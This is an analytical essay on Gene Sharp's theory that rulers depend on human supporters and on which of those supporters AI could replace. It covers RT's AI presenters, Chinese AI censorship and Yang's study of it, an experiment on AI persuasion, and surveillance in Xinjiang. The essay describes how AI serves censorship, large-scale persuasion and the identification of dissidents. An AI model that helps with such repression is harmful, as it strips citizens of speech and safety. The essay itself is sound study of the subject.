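# Which of a ruler's human supporters AI could replace, and in what order

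## What rulers need from other people, and what it means for AI to replace them

A ruler, whether a president, a monarch or a party leadership, governs through other people. Soldiers and police enforce orders, officials assess taxes and pay pensions, broadcasters carry the government's account of events, and workers produce the wealth that pays for the rest. Any of these groups can refuse, and governments have fallen when enough people refused at once. In the second half of the twentieth century, scholars of nonviolent resistance built a theory of political power on this dependence. AI software now drafts documents, sorts messages and monitors camera feeds, and armed drones and ground robots do some of the work of soldiers. If machines can do the work of a ruler's supporters, refusal may lose its force, much sooner for some groups than for others.

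### Sharp's argument about dependent rulers

The best-known account of rulers' dependence on other people comes from Gene Sharp (1928–2018), an American political scientist who published *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* in 1973. His writings influenced opposition movements from Serbia to Burma, according to Horgan's *How to Resist an Unjust Regime Nonviolently*, and Iranian officials thought him dangerous enough to accuse him of being a CIA agent.

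Sharp started from something almost too plain to argue with. A ruler's own body and mind hold no more power than anybody else's, he wrote in a passage that ICNC (2016), the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, circulates. The power to rule must therefore come from outside the ruler, and one can go and look for where. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, counted six sources:

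- authority, meaning how far people accept the ruler's right to command;
- human resources, the number of people who obey and assist, and the way they organise;
- skills and knowledge that those people can supply;
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology;
- material resources, including money, property, transport and communications;
- sanctions, the punishments that a ruler can threaten or inflict.

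Rulers need other people even for material resources. A ruler can own a mine or a bank account, but somebody has to dig the ore and honour the cheques.

Sharp accepted that rulers can often force people to cooperate, because part of the population usually stays loyal, and loyal police and soldiers can punish the rest. But the police and soldiers are subjects too. Something other than punishment, perhaps pay or belief, has to hold them together, and it can fail. Punishment also works only if its targets fear it enough to go back to work. Sharp further argued that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control is, the more helpers the ruler needs. AI threatens this claim more directly than any other part of his theory.

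Sharp thought that refusal works only if it spreads widely, lasts through repression and runs through organisations, since a ruler can deal one by one with people who are not organised. In his account, how far refusal thwarts a ruler depends on how many people disobey, how many institutions stop cooperating, and how much the ruler depends on them. Resistance movements try to increase the first two, while AI could reduce the ruler's dependence.

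*From Dictatorship to Democracy* (Sharp 1993), a handbook for opposition movements, illustrates the point with a fourteenth-century Chinese fable. An old man made his monkeys gather fruit in the mountains and give him a tenth of it, under threat of flogging. One day a small monkey asked whether the old man had planted the trees, and he had not. That night the monkeys tore down their stockade, took his stores and left for the woods. The old man starved because he had no other way to get fruit.

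Sharp cited East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where Communist rule gave way within weeks in 1989, and the Philippines, where Ferdinand Marcos fell as quickly in 1986. In Poland it took ten years. The same handbook also lists China, Burma and Tibet, where mass defiance left the rulers in place. These cases support the limited claim that people can bring down a government that needs them if they withdraw their cooperation and keep it withdrawn. How often they manage to do so is a separate question, and Sharp did not claim it was easy.

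### Pillars of support

Activist trainers teach this idea with an image of institutions holding up a ruler as columns hold up a roof. ICNC republishes the version that Srdja Popovic and four co-authors wrote for the *CANVAS Core Curriculum* (2007), the manual of the Centre for Applied Nonviolent Action and Strategies. The manual points out that rulers cannot by themselves collect taxes, keep trains on time, print money or even milk a cow. It uses the term "pillars of support" for the organisations that do these things for them, such as the police, the civil service, business groups and labour groups. These organisations can stop supporting the ruler, and they can also join the opposition.

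Norway's teachers were such a pillar. In 1942, during the German occupation, the country's puppet leader, Vidkun Quisling, ordered them to join a corporation meant to promote fascist principles. Horgan reports that as many as 10,000 of the 12,000 refused and signed statements of protest. Quisling had 1,000 of them arrested and sent to concentration camps. The others held out, and he eventually gave in and released the prisoners.

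The arrests removed about one teacher in twelve, which was enough to frighten the rest, but the government had no one to replace them. A pillar has power over a ruler when its members have a skill, act together and cannot easily be replaced. The teachers blocked one policy, though the government lasted until the German surrender in 1945. In Sharp's terms, Quisling was short of authority as well as skills. A machine might have delivered the lessons, but he also wanted the teachers to lend their names to his project, and a machine's signature would probably have been worth little to him.

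### The claim that the dependence may end

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, previously helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and has criticised both the industry and the government (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). His essay *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which opened the team's blog on 20 August, starts from a premise close to Sharp's. He writes that political and military power has always depended on the labour and support of soldiers, police and officials, and on taxpayers' willingness to pay for it.

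Ball then suggests that rulers may stop depending on people in each of these ways. Autonomous systems may soon let states project force, at home and abroad, without cooperative soldiers or police. States may draw their revenue from the output of data centres instead of people's work, and machines could largely run the bureaucracy. Power would then no longer require what he calls a society-wide bargain, and most people would have little or no say in the negotiations. He adds that people could keep voting for their representatives while they were losing their power.

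Others had made parts of the argument before him. A research summary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, warned that a perfectly obedient bureaucracy of AI systems would let leaders wear the state "like an exoskeleton" and get around human checks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is about the narrower danger that a few people could seize power with an AI workforce loyal to them alone. Ball's version is useful because it is the broadest, covering force, money and administration together, and it applies even without a coup or anyone in particular with bad intentions.

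Ball's claim is also the opening statement of a blog, written in his own name and not as OpenAI's position. He hedges it with "may", gives no cases, and does not estimate how many soldiers or clerks a state could do without, or by when. The claim is also more modest than it first sounds, since a ruler who no longer needs a bargain with society could still need one with a few thousand people. Sharp and Ball do not disagree about the past. The open question is whether close control of a large population will still require many willing helpers, and answering it means examining each group of helpers separately.

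### Productivity, monitoring and substitution

AI can change a ruler's position in three ways, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

AI can make the people who cooperate with a ruler more productive. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein (2026) lists scale, speed and efficiency as AI's main advantages to authoritarian leaders, and notes that the same tools help activists organise and expose corruption. More productive workers can still refuse to cooperate, and whether the ruler is safer depends on how scarce their skills are. Suppose a tax office employs 1,000 assessors and software lets each do the work of ten. Before the software, a walkout by 900 would have left 90% of returns unprocessed. With it, the 100 who stay can process them all, and a ruler can find 100 loyal assessors more easily than 1,000. But if the office shrinks to 100 specialists who can't be replaced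 quickly, a walkout by 50 stops half the work, whereas a walkout by 50 of the original 1,000 would have stopped 5%.

AI can also monitor people who still do the work themselves. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that officials who slow-walk orders, leak documents and refuse to cooperate have quietly protected democracy, and warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root them out. These officials can still refuse, but at greater risk. The risk increases only if someone, usually a human, acts on the AI's findings. Lian's central point in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) is that a regime that sees everything still relies on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

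Monitoring should work best against individuals who shirk alone. It adds little once a whole ministry has walked out, since the ruler will already know. It might still help earlier, while a few people are sounding out their colleagues, because resistance in Sharp's theory requires people to act together, and monitoring can catch them before they do.

With substitution, a machine does the task, so nobody in that post is left to refuse. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky distinguishes substitution from monitoring in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), which summarises an article he wrote with the security researcher Bruce Schneier. His academic terms for the two are "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution". "Agency" here refers to a problem from economics, the difficulty of getting a delegate to serve the delegator's interests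 rather than the delegate's own. A system that flags a sudden change in a local official's spending is monitoring. The official keeps the job, and the ruler no longer relies on informants, who have interests of their own. Software that decides the official's cases is substitution, at least for those cases. Most jobs contain many tasks, so a government can automate half of an official's work and still depend on the official for the rest.

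Both routes appeal to rulers because of what scholars of autocracy call the loyalty-competence trade-off. Able subordinates are dangerous to a ruler; a general who wins wars, for example, has troops who admire him and is well placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to promote mediocre people, who are safer, and Gunitsky describes the result as a state that governs badly and cannot handle a crisis. Sharp's 1993 list of the weaknesses of dictatorships includes much of the same damage: subordinates too frightened to report accurately, a bureaucracy that grows less competent, and sections of the army or police that pursue their own aims.

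Monitoring could ease the trade-off by letting a ruler appoint able people and watch them, but Sharp also counts excessive controls among the things that make a dictatorship ineffective. Replacing people with AI could ease it further by providing ability without ambition. Gunitsky writes that if this worked completely, it would remove a dilemma as old as the first empires. He does not expect it to, chiefly because the engineers who run the machines would become the new guard on whom the ruler depends.

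### Four questions, and three kinds of order

Claims about AI and power are easier to check when they concern a particular group in a particular country. Four questions cover what matters about such a group.

1. What did these people do for the ruler, and how could they refuse? A soldier can decline to fire, an official can lose a file, and a worker can stay at home. Some refusals stop the task at once and others only slow it.
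2. What does AI do in their place now, and how well? Here it matters whether the system makes them more productive, monitors them or does the task, and whether the evidence is an announcement, a trial or years of use.
3. Who is still needed? The answer has to include how many people, with what skills, and how quickly the ruler could find others. A hundred conscripts and a hundred engineers who understand a surveillance system are very different dependencies.
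4. Would the arrangement survive mass refusal? Refusal here includes that of the people who maintain, supply and supervise the machines, as well as that of the group the machines replaced.

Published claims most often omit the last question. An arrangement can look fully automatic on an ordinary day because the people it depends on have all come to work.

It also explains why "in what order" is ambiguous. It can mean the order in which machines become technically able to do each group's tasks, which puts work with text and images before work that involves moving through a crowded street. Or it can mean the order in which governments put the machines into service, which also depends on budgets, procurement rules, law and resistance from people whose jobs are at stake. The two orders may differ, since one ministry may take years to adopt software that could already write its letters, while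 another may buy a system on a vendor's promise before it works.

"Order" can also mean the order in which a ruler could safely do without people in a crisis. This is the hardest standard to meet, and accuracy on an ordinary day is not enough. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes the difficulty for systems that predict who is a threat. Such a system needs a threshold of suspicion above which the authorities act. A low threshold leads them to punish many harmless people and create a backlash, while a high one causes them to miss real opponents. According to the paper, China's authorities have swung between tightening control and abruptly loosening it. A policeman faces the same dilemma, but he can reconsider when he sees what is happening on the street. Mass refusal makes the problem worse, because large numbers of ordinary people begin to behave in ways that only a handful of opponents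 used to, and the patterns the system learned in quiet years no longer reliably identify opponents.

A ruler can judge the technical ability of AI systems from a demonstration and can order their deployment. But the ruler can find out whether the systems are enough in a crisis only when people refuse to obey, and by then the staff the systems replaced may be among the protesters.

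## Censors, journalists and propagandists: Russian television and Chinese censorship

On the evening of 14 March 2022, less than three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at the state broadcaster Channel One, ran onto the set of its main news programme and held up a poster behind the presenter. The programme has run since Soviet times and millions of people watch it, particularly older Russians, according to The Moscow Times' *Protester Interrupts Russian TV News With Anti-War Poster* (2022). The poster called for an end to the war and urged viewers not to believe the propaganda. After several seconds the channel switched to another report. Police held Ovsyannikova overnight and a court fined her 30,000 rubles, about $250, according to Meduza's *'Everyone knows they're lying'* (2022). *Anti-War Protester Fined After Disrupting Russian News Program*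 reports that the fine was for a video she had recorded beforehand, not for the studio protest.

Journalists who work for a ruler can resign, soften a story or, very rarely, contradict it on air. The power of Ovsyannikova's protest came from her access to a live studio with an audience of millions and from the example she set to colleagues. It had little to do with withdrawing her labour, because a television channel can replace one editor within days, whereas Quisling could not find substitutes for thousands of Norwegian teachers. The day after her protest, Meyer (2022) reported in *'They can't lock us all away'* that other Russian television journalists were starting to waver.

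### Presenters who do not exist

In the autumn of 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the editor-in-chief of RT, the Kremlin's international broadcaster, said that a "significant proportion" of its presenters did not exist and that AI had created them. Techdirt's *Editor in chief of RT, Russia's main propaganda network* (2024) repeated the claim with open doubt. Simonyan explained why RT used artificial presenters in an interview with the newspaper *Vedomosti*, which Meduza's *At the Margaritas of madness* (2024) translated. She said they cost much less than real ones and let RT launch many more projects. They need no salary, insurance or pep talks, they don't telephone in tears in the middle of the night, and the police don't arrest them or raid their homes. She called this "both wonderful and terrifying".

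Simonyan cited budget and staff problems and did not mention disloyalty, so it would be a stretch to take her reasons as evidence that RT adopted AI to protect itself from protests like Ovsyannikova's. The technology may still have that effect, because a generated presenter can't resign on air and a protester can't run onto the set of a programme that has no live studio. But Ovsyannikova was an editor, not a presenter, and editors can still refuse to cooperate as long as people choose the stories and check the finished programme. RT also needs technicians. Simonyan said that it began with Western neural networks and started developing its own after the invasion, a task she left to the IT team because she understood none of it.

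Other Russian broadcasters have modelled AI presenters on real people or kept human presenters alongside them. Zvezda, the defence ministry's television station, airs a weekly satirical show whose makers claim that a neural network picks the topics. Its host, "Natasha", is an avatar intentionally modelled on a real journalist, Nataliya Metlina, according to 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show*. A report preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories, describes a channel that had an AI weather presenter but did not yet plan to drop its human one. These announcements and novelty programmes don't establish that a broadcaster could run its main news for months without journalists.

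Synthetic presenters also do only a small part of a propagandist's job. Somebody still has to produce the content and control the channels that carry it and any rival content, and the audience has to believe at least some of it. Many Western countries banned RT after the invasion of Ukraine. Cheaper presenters let RT make more programmes for the audiences it still has, but they can't reopen a channel that a foreign government has closed.

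### The human scale of the Chinese system

China offers a better test than Russia because its system for managing public opinion was already vast before language models existed. The government had long been suspected of hiring as many as 2 million people to post deceptively on social media under false names. They were called the "50-cent party" after their supposed fee per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017), which recounts these suspicions, estimates the output at 448 million posts a year, a figure also given in Harvard Gazette's *Behind China's viral curtain*. If there really were 2 million posters, each wrote on average only four or five posts a week.

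Most of the writers were government employees posting in their spare time, and King found no evidence that they earned extra for it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*. They also seldom argued with critics, so their reputation for paid argument was largely wrong. They praised the country and its revolutionary history, often in bursts that drew attention away from events people might organise around.

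Large language models are well suited to this job. The posts are short and repetitive, and they only need to fill the screen, not convince anyone. Margaret Roberts, one of the paper's three authors, told the China scholar Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that she expected such posting to be automated and that it largely had been already. If she is right, the officials who once wrote the posts have lost one small way to refuse the government. It still depends on them much as before because they have other duties.

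Censors decided what other people could say. In the early years of the Chinese internet, reviewers at government agencies and technology firms read and deleted posts by hand. "Public opinion monitoring", which includes tracking what people say as well as removing it, employs tens of thousands of people, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). By 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for reviewers to read everything they wrote.

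### How machines censor, and where people remain

The Chinese government leaves much of the censorship to companies. Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, described the arrangement to Truex as delegated censorship, in which the government sets the standard, the companies must comply, and the internet regulator regularly reports the corrections it has ordered. Since 2023 the rules have also covered generative AI. Among other things, a model may not produce content that incites subversion of state power, so developers must keep politically sensitive data out of training and filter the output, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

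Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes the division of labour in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Together with a leaked dataset that came to light in 2025, Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, gives a fairly clear picture of how a large platform handles a post:

1. Software scans text, photos and video as users send them.
2. A model classifies the item and ranks its sensitivity. The leaked dataset contained 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts, or written instructions, that tell a language model how to do this.
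3. The system automatically blocks or removes items that it scores as clearly forbidden, sometimes before anyone else has seen them.
4. Human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases.

In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. One user of WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about immortality. Law recounts that the message appeared on the sender's desktop but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. The system did all of the censor's work on this private message.

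Language models improve on the older method of blocking listed words because they can classify a sentence by its meaning. A security researcher found the 133,000 examples in an unsecured database on a server belonging to the Chinese search company Baidu, though TechCrunch cautioned that this did not prove Baidu was involved. Chinese models also filter images, according to an Australian think tank's report summarised by the Human Rights Foundation.

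Chatbots add another kind of censorship, since the company that runs one decides what it will answer. Pan was using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to plan a relative's visit to the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong. The whole exchange disappeared, including the ticket prices and opening times she wanted. Deleting too much does the government little harm when it only affects a tourist. The next section covers the more serious false alarms that police systems raise when they search for dissidents.

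Law says people remain in the process because machines misread things. Users invent homophones, puns and allusions to get past the filters, and recognising them takes someone steeped in the culture, which is also why outsourcing the work to foreigners fails. Human analysts also review the network-level alerts that AI systems raise about suspicious users, decide how to respond and adjust the systems' sensitivity. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has cut the overall cost of keeping order in China, and he expects human oversight to last for the foreseeable future. His optimism may reflect his opposition to the government and his wish to encourage other opponents, but his description of the reviewers' role is plausible without it.

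### Yang's experiment on censorship AI

The best evidence on how such systems might fail comes from Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University. He scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a political-sensitivity model that an unnamed Chinese social media company had used. He then simulated what happened when the model received different kinds of additional training data. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes the work in detail.

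A model learns to recognise forbidden speech from examples, and repression makes the examples scarce. If one post in 100 attacks the government when people speak freely, a training set of a million posts contains 10,000 attacks. After years of punishment, the share might fall to one in 10,000, leaving 100 examples, many of them veiled. Collecting ten million posts from the same platform would raise the number to 1,000, but most would repeat the same evasions. In a crisis, people who had kept quiet start to say what they think, and the model has to classify many sentences unlike any in its training data.

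Yang's results in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* fit this account. The model's accuracy fell as repression increased, and it fell most during political crises. An authoritarian government's censors benefit from free speech abroad. Adding more censored data barely helped the model, but adding Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects improved its accuracy significantly, because users there had written what people on Weibo avoided.

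Law is more skeptical of the foreign data. The slang and style of political talk inside China differ from those on Western platforms, and he cites simulations in which the added data did not make up for the bias. The two accounts can both be true, since the extra data could help a good deal without fully correcting the bias.

A more serious question is how far the result applies to current systems. Farrell described the experiment in July 2023, before platforms had had much time to use large language models as censors. These models are usually trained on enormous amounts of text from the open internet, which is roughly the remedy that helped in Yang's simulation. Officials can also describe a new slogan in a prompt instead of collecting thousands of examples. But the Chinese rules on training data push developers to remove the material a censor would need. Roberts raised this problem with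 Truex, saying that a model trained to avoid politics may be bad at spotting it. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the effect is today, and the secrecy about the company in Yang's study makes even the older result hard to check.

The 2022 protests against China's zero-COVID policy came before most of these models. According to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, opposition to the lockdowns grew over months despite heavy online censorship and ended in direct criticism of the central leadership. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contain no words for a text filter to catch. A censor who knows what the sheets mean can easily tell a system to block pictures of them, but a protest can spread before somebody notices and gives the order.

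If the reviewers walked out on a quiet day, the automatic filters would probably still delete most of what the government wants removed. During an uprising there would be many more ambiguous cases and nobody to judge them. A government could then switch to blunter methods. Virtual private networks, which let users get around the national firewall, often work in China until a politically sensitive moment, when the authorities cut them off, according to speakers in the National Endowment for Democracy's *China Salon Event Summary*. Blocking everything doubtful takes far less judgement than sorting it, but it also cuts off business and harmless conversation, and it alerts people who had noticed nothing that something is wrong.

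So AI has probably cut the number of censors a ruler needs day to day more than the number needed in a crisis. The ruler still needs at least a few people who understand new slang, a few who turn political orders into instructions for the software, and the engineers who tune the filters. Governments without such people can buy part of the system from abroad. Documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a company connected with China's firewall, show that it has exported censorship and surveillance technology to countries including Myanmar and Kazakhstan, according to the OECD's *Massive Leak Exposes AI-Powered Censorship and Surveillance Behind China's Great Firewall* (2025).

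### Whether machines can persuade

Changing people's minds is a different task from filling screens or deleting posts. The strongest recent evidence on persuasion comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders.

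In the main experiments each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Relative to that group, random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI models moved them by about 13 points. Coaching, which included practice against the AI, narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it.

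The models were more persuasive because they wrote more, and faster. They produced messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Both findings favor propagandists who don't care about accuracy.

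In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control, while conversations with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A ruler who wanted lasting belief would need to repeat the conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

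### From a paid survey to a distrusted state

Participants in the British study were volunteers paid to complete the conversation. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine, and they had no particular reason to suspect that partner's motives. A citizen who receives a message from a government that has lied to her does have a reason to be suspicious. Earlier research suggests that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but such a label does not identify the government as the sender. The experiments did not test the effect of a distrusted sender.

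Pan has another reason to doubt that the laboratory effects will show up in ordinary life. In an election every party will use the same tools, and voters have limited attention. The first point is weaker in a dictatorship, where censorship removes the rivals. The British participants were in a similar position, hearing one side at length with no rival to answer it. Limited attention still matters, since few people will spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a government account. Chatbots could get around this because people go to them with questions. Pan and Roberts both worry about a future in which most people learn about the world from a handful of models, and whoever controls those models has a great deal of influence without having to seek an audience.

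How much a ruler loses by being disbelieved depends on what the propaganda is for. The fabricated posts that King and colleagues studied were meant to distract people, and distraction works even on readers who trust nobody. Persuading people to volunteer for a war or accept hardship takes something closer to what Sharp called authority. Zvezda's use of a known journalist's face suggests that its producers wanted some of her standing with viewers. A journalist can refuse to lend her name, but a state willing to copy her face may do so without her consent.

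A state can also hide that it is the one speaking. If people come to trust the disguised speaker, their distrust of the state no longer protects them. In February 2025 OpenAI said that it had caught several Chinese entities using language models to track anti-government posts and to smear dissidents, TechCrunch reported. This was mostly a gain in productivity, in the terms of the previous section. The models read and wrote faster than staff could, but people in those organisations had presumably still chosen whom to follow and whom to discredit. Hackenburg and colleagues report that more recent operations go further and use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public, citing among other sources a threat report that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026.

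The disguise needs accounts on platforms that the state may not control, and those platforms' identity checks limit how many people even a very persuasive machine can reach. It also needs a model, and a company that sells access to one can see what its customers do with it, which is how OpenAI found the Chinese operators. RT's development of its own networks would protect it from being discovered this way, but only while its IT team was willing to keep them running.

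## Surveillance and police work: Xinjiang and Iran

Software, perhaps with a human reviewer, can censor a message, but arresting its author takes people willing to go out and detain that person. Political policing has always involved both finding opponents and acting against them, and rulers have usually needed a large staff for each.

### The Stasi's manpower

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the usual benchmark for a police state that ran on human labour. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of about 16.4 million, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. Historians commonly estimate that another 170,000 to 190,000 people, about one in 90, informed for it unofficially, though some put the number lower. The full-time figure includes foreign spies, bodyguards and a regiment of guards, so fewer than 91,000 employees watched the population. Even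 so, few governments have employed so many secret police per head.

The work required these numbers because people had to open letters, listen to tapped calls, and type and file the transcripts, while colleagues and neighbours had to report what people said in private. Software can now transcribe and summarise a call and search it along with millions of others. It can also do part of the informant's job, because people now type into their phones much of what they once said at home.

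The Stasi's information did not save the East German government. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. These forces held back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. The Stasi had informants inside the opposition groups, so better surveillance probably would not have changed the outcome.

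### Xinjiang's platform and its police

Xinjiang, in north-western China, has about 25 million people, many of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Its police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' home visits and lists people for investigation. Human Rights Watch took apart a mobile app that officials used with the platform and reported in 2019 that the grounds for suspicion included using certain messaging software, consuming too much electricity and avoiding the front door. The wider system, which PRIO describes as combining biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores, repressed people on a previously unimaginable scale.

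The platform produced names, but people had to find, question, transport and guard the suspects. In one week in June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for its internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention.

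Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted official job advertisements and found that Xinjiang sought more than 90,000 recruits for police and other security posts in the year after August 2016, when a new regional party secretary took over. That was about twelve times the number in 2009. If the government filled every post, it added about one security worker for every 280 inhabitants to its existing police. The Stasi at its largest had one employee for every 180 East Germans.

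Job advertisements show how many workers a government wanted and of what kind, but it may have hired fewer. Most of the posts were for assistant police. They required little education but paid comparatively well, so they attracted applicants from the minorities whom the police were watching. Such recruits are easy to replace one by one, but their wages gave some Uyghur families a reason to cooperate, and a camera network can't provide that incentive.

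The hiring took place in the same years and places as the introduction of the new technology. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) describes the two as working in tandem in Xinjiang and in the national COVID-19 controls. The human part is "grid management", in which local authorities divide a neighbourhood into small cells and make a worker responsible for knowing what happens in each. This worker can learn that a man has stopped drinking or that a family has a visitor, and enter it into the system.

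*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Xinjiang's platform with five systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. One of the features it lists as enabling authoritarian practices is "weak user compliance", meaning that the people who are supposed to check the machine don't do so properly. An officer who approves whatever the platform proposes could still refuse, but he no longer checks it for mistakes.

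AI also has trouble with minority languages. In *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, a prize-winning essay published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the student Oliver Lopez examines a new Chinese law on ethnic unity that extends into schools and homes, and argues that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce it. But when he tested Chinese models, they would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian. He found that the state has been building data in minority languages, but that the progress has not reached commercial models. Police systems may be better than the products he tested. Unless they are, a government that wants to understand what its minorities say to one another needs people who speak their languages, many of whom belong to those minorities.

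### Informants in the rest of China

Xinjiang is an extreme case, and one could object that cameras are enough in the rest of China, which has bought many of them. ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices for surveillance technology from 2004 to May 2020. A 2015 policy document from nine party and government bodies called for networked video surveillance across the country.

Minxin Pei, a political scientist, argues in his book *The Sentinel State* that the party's organisation matters more than its technology. His evidence comes from the yearbooks in which local governments and police bureaus summarise their work, as he explains in China Books Review (2024). The yearbooks describe networks of informants. Some report people suspected of ordinary crimes, and others watch dissidents, members of underground churches, or practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that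 China banned in 1999. Pei estimates that 10 to 15 million people, or 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, inform for the state. The upper end is about the same as the proportion who informed for the Stasi.

Local officials write the yearbooks to record their accomplishments, so they have a motive to inflate the lists, and many informants probably report little. But the network would still be large even if the lists exaggerate it. PRIO also describes neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations as part of China's capacity for control, and notes that Beijing built its digital tools on top of these over decades.

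Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, stresses the opposite trend, in which AI takes over tasks that police once did while officers sit in command centres. Pei and Weber may be describing different work. A camera can replace an officer who stood at a crossing looking for a stolen car. It is much worse at detecting that three factory workers intend to petition the provincial government next week, which a colleague may hear over lunch. If the workers arrange it in a group chat, software could detect it too.

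PRIO's researchers think that packaged surveillance systems may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones, since a government that could never have built China's system can now buy its main parts. In 2018 CloudWalk, a Chinese company that supplies facial recognition to police in Xinjiang, reportedly signed a deal to supply it to Zimbabwe's security services, according to the Carnegie Endowment. These systems let a government identify people quickly, but they don't provide a worker in every block who knows the residents, or police who can reach them all.

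### Two studies of surveillance and policing

Two quantitative studies from China measure what happens to policing when surveillance technology arrives. Their results look contradictory at first.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched episodes of local unrest since the early 2010s with purchases of facial-recognition software by local police agencies. Purchases rose slightly just before an episode and much more in the quarter after it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which the software needs.

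Showing that the software worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison would make it look useless or even harmful, and a town might calm down after a protest for unrelated reasons. The economists therefore looked at weather conditions that make protest more likely and that the police can't influence. The same weather produced less unrest in places that had already accumulated more police AI. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference, which counts against the explanation that these places were calmer because they were richer or more modern.

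Police agencies that bought more facial recognition also went on to hire fewer staff, and their hiring shifted towards more skilled desk jobs that complement the technology. This is the best evidence that AI replaces some police labour, but it concerns only hiring, and the agencies still have the officers they recruited before. The shift towards skilled jobs also gives the remaining staff more leverage, because a trained analyst takes longer to replace than a patrol officer.

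The unrest data come from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, so if local censorship improved along with policing, some of the apparent calm could be unrest that went unreported. The economists do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability. The China Dissent Monitor, which PRIO cites, has recorded a continuing rise in protest. Both findings can be true, since protests could rise everywhere but rise less where the police have better software.

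Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an earlier and broader system, the Golden Shield Project, which China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998 to make the police more effective. It began with population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance, and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare the change in counties that had finished the system with the change over the same years in counties that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. After completion, public security spending and the number of political prisoners rose, while spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods fell. The results held when he matched similar counties and allowed for earlier trends.

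Xu's explanation is that a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented has to keep everyone fairly content, with services that are open to all, so that the committed few find no followers. Once surveillance identifies those few, arresting them costs less than pleasing everybody. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that can't live on oil or similar income.

On this evidence, surveillance led to more police work, because each newly identified opponent was someone to question, follow or imprison. The technology partly replaced the government's effort to satisfy its citizens, and rulers relied more on the police. This is close to Dean Ball's fear that states will stop needing a bargain with society.

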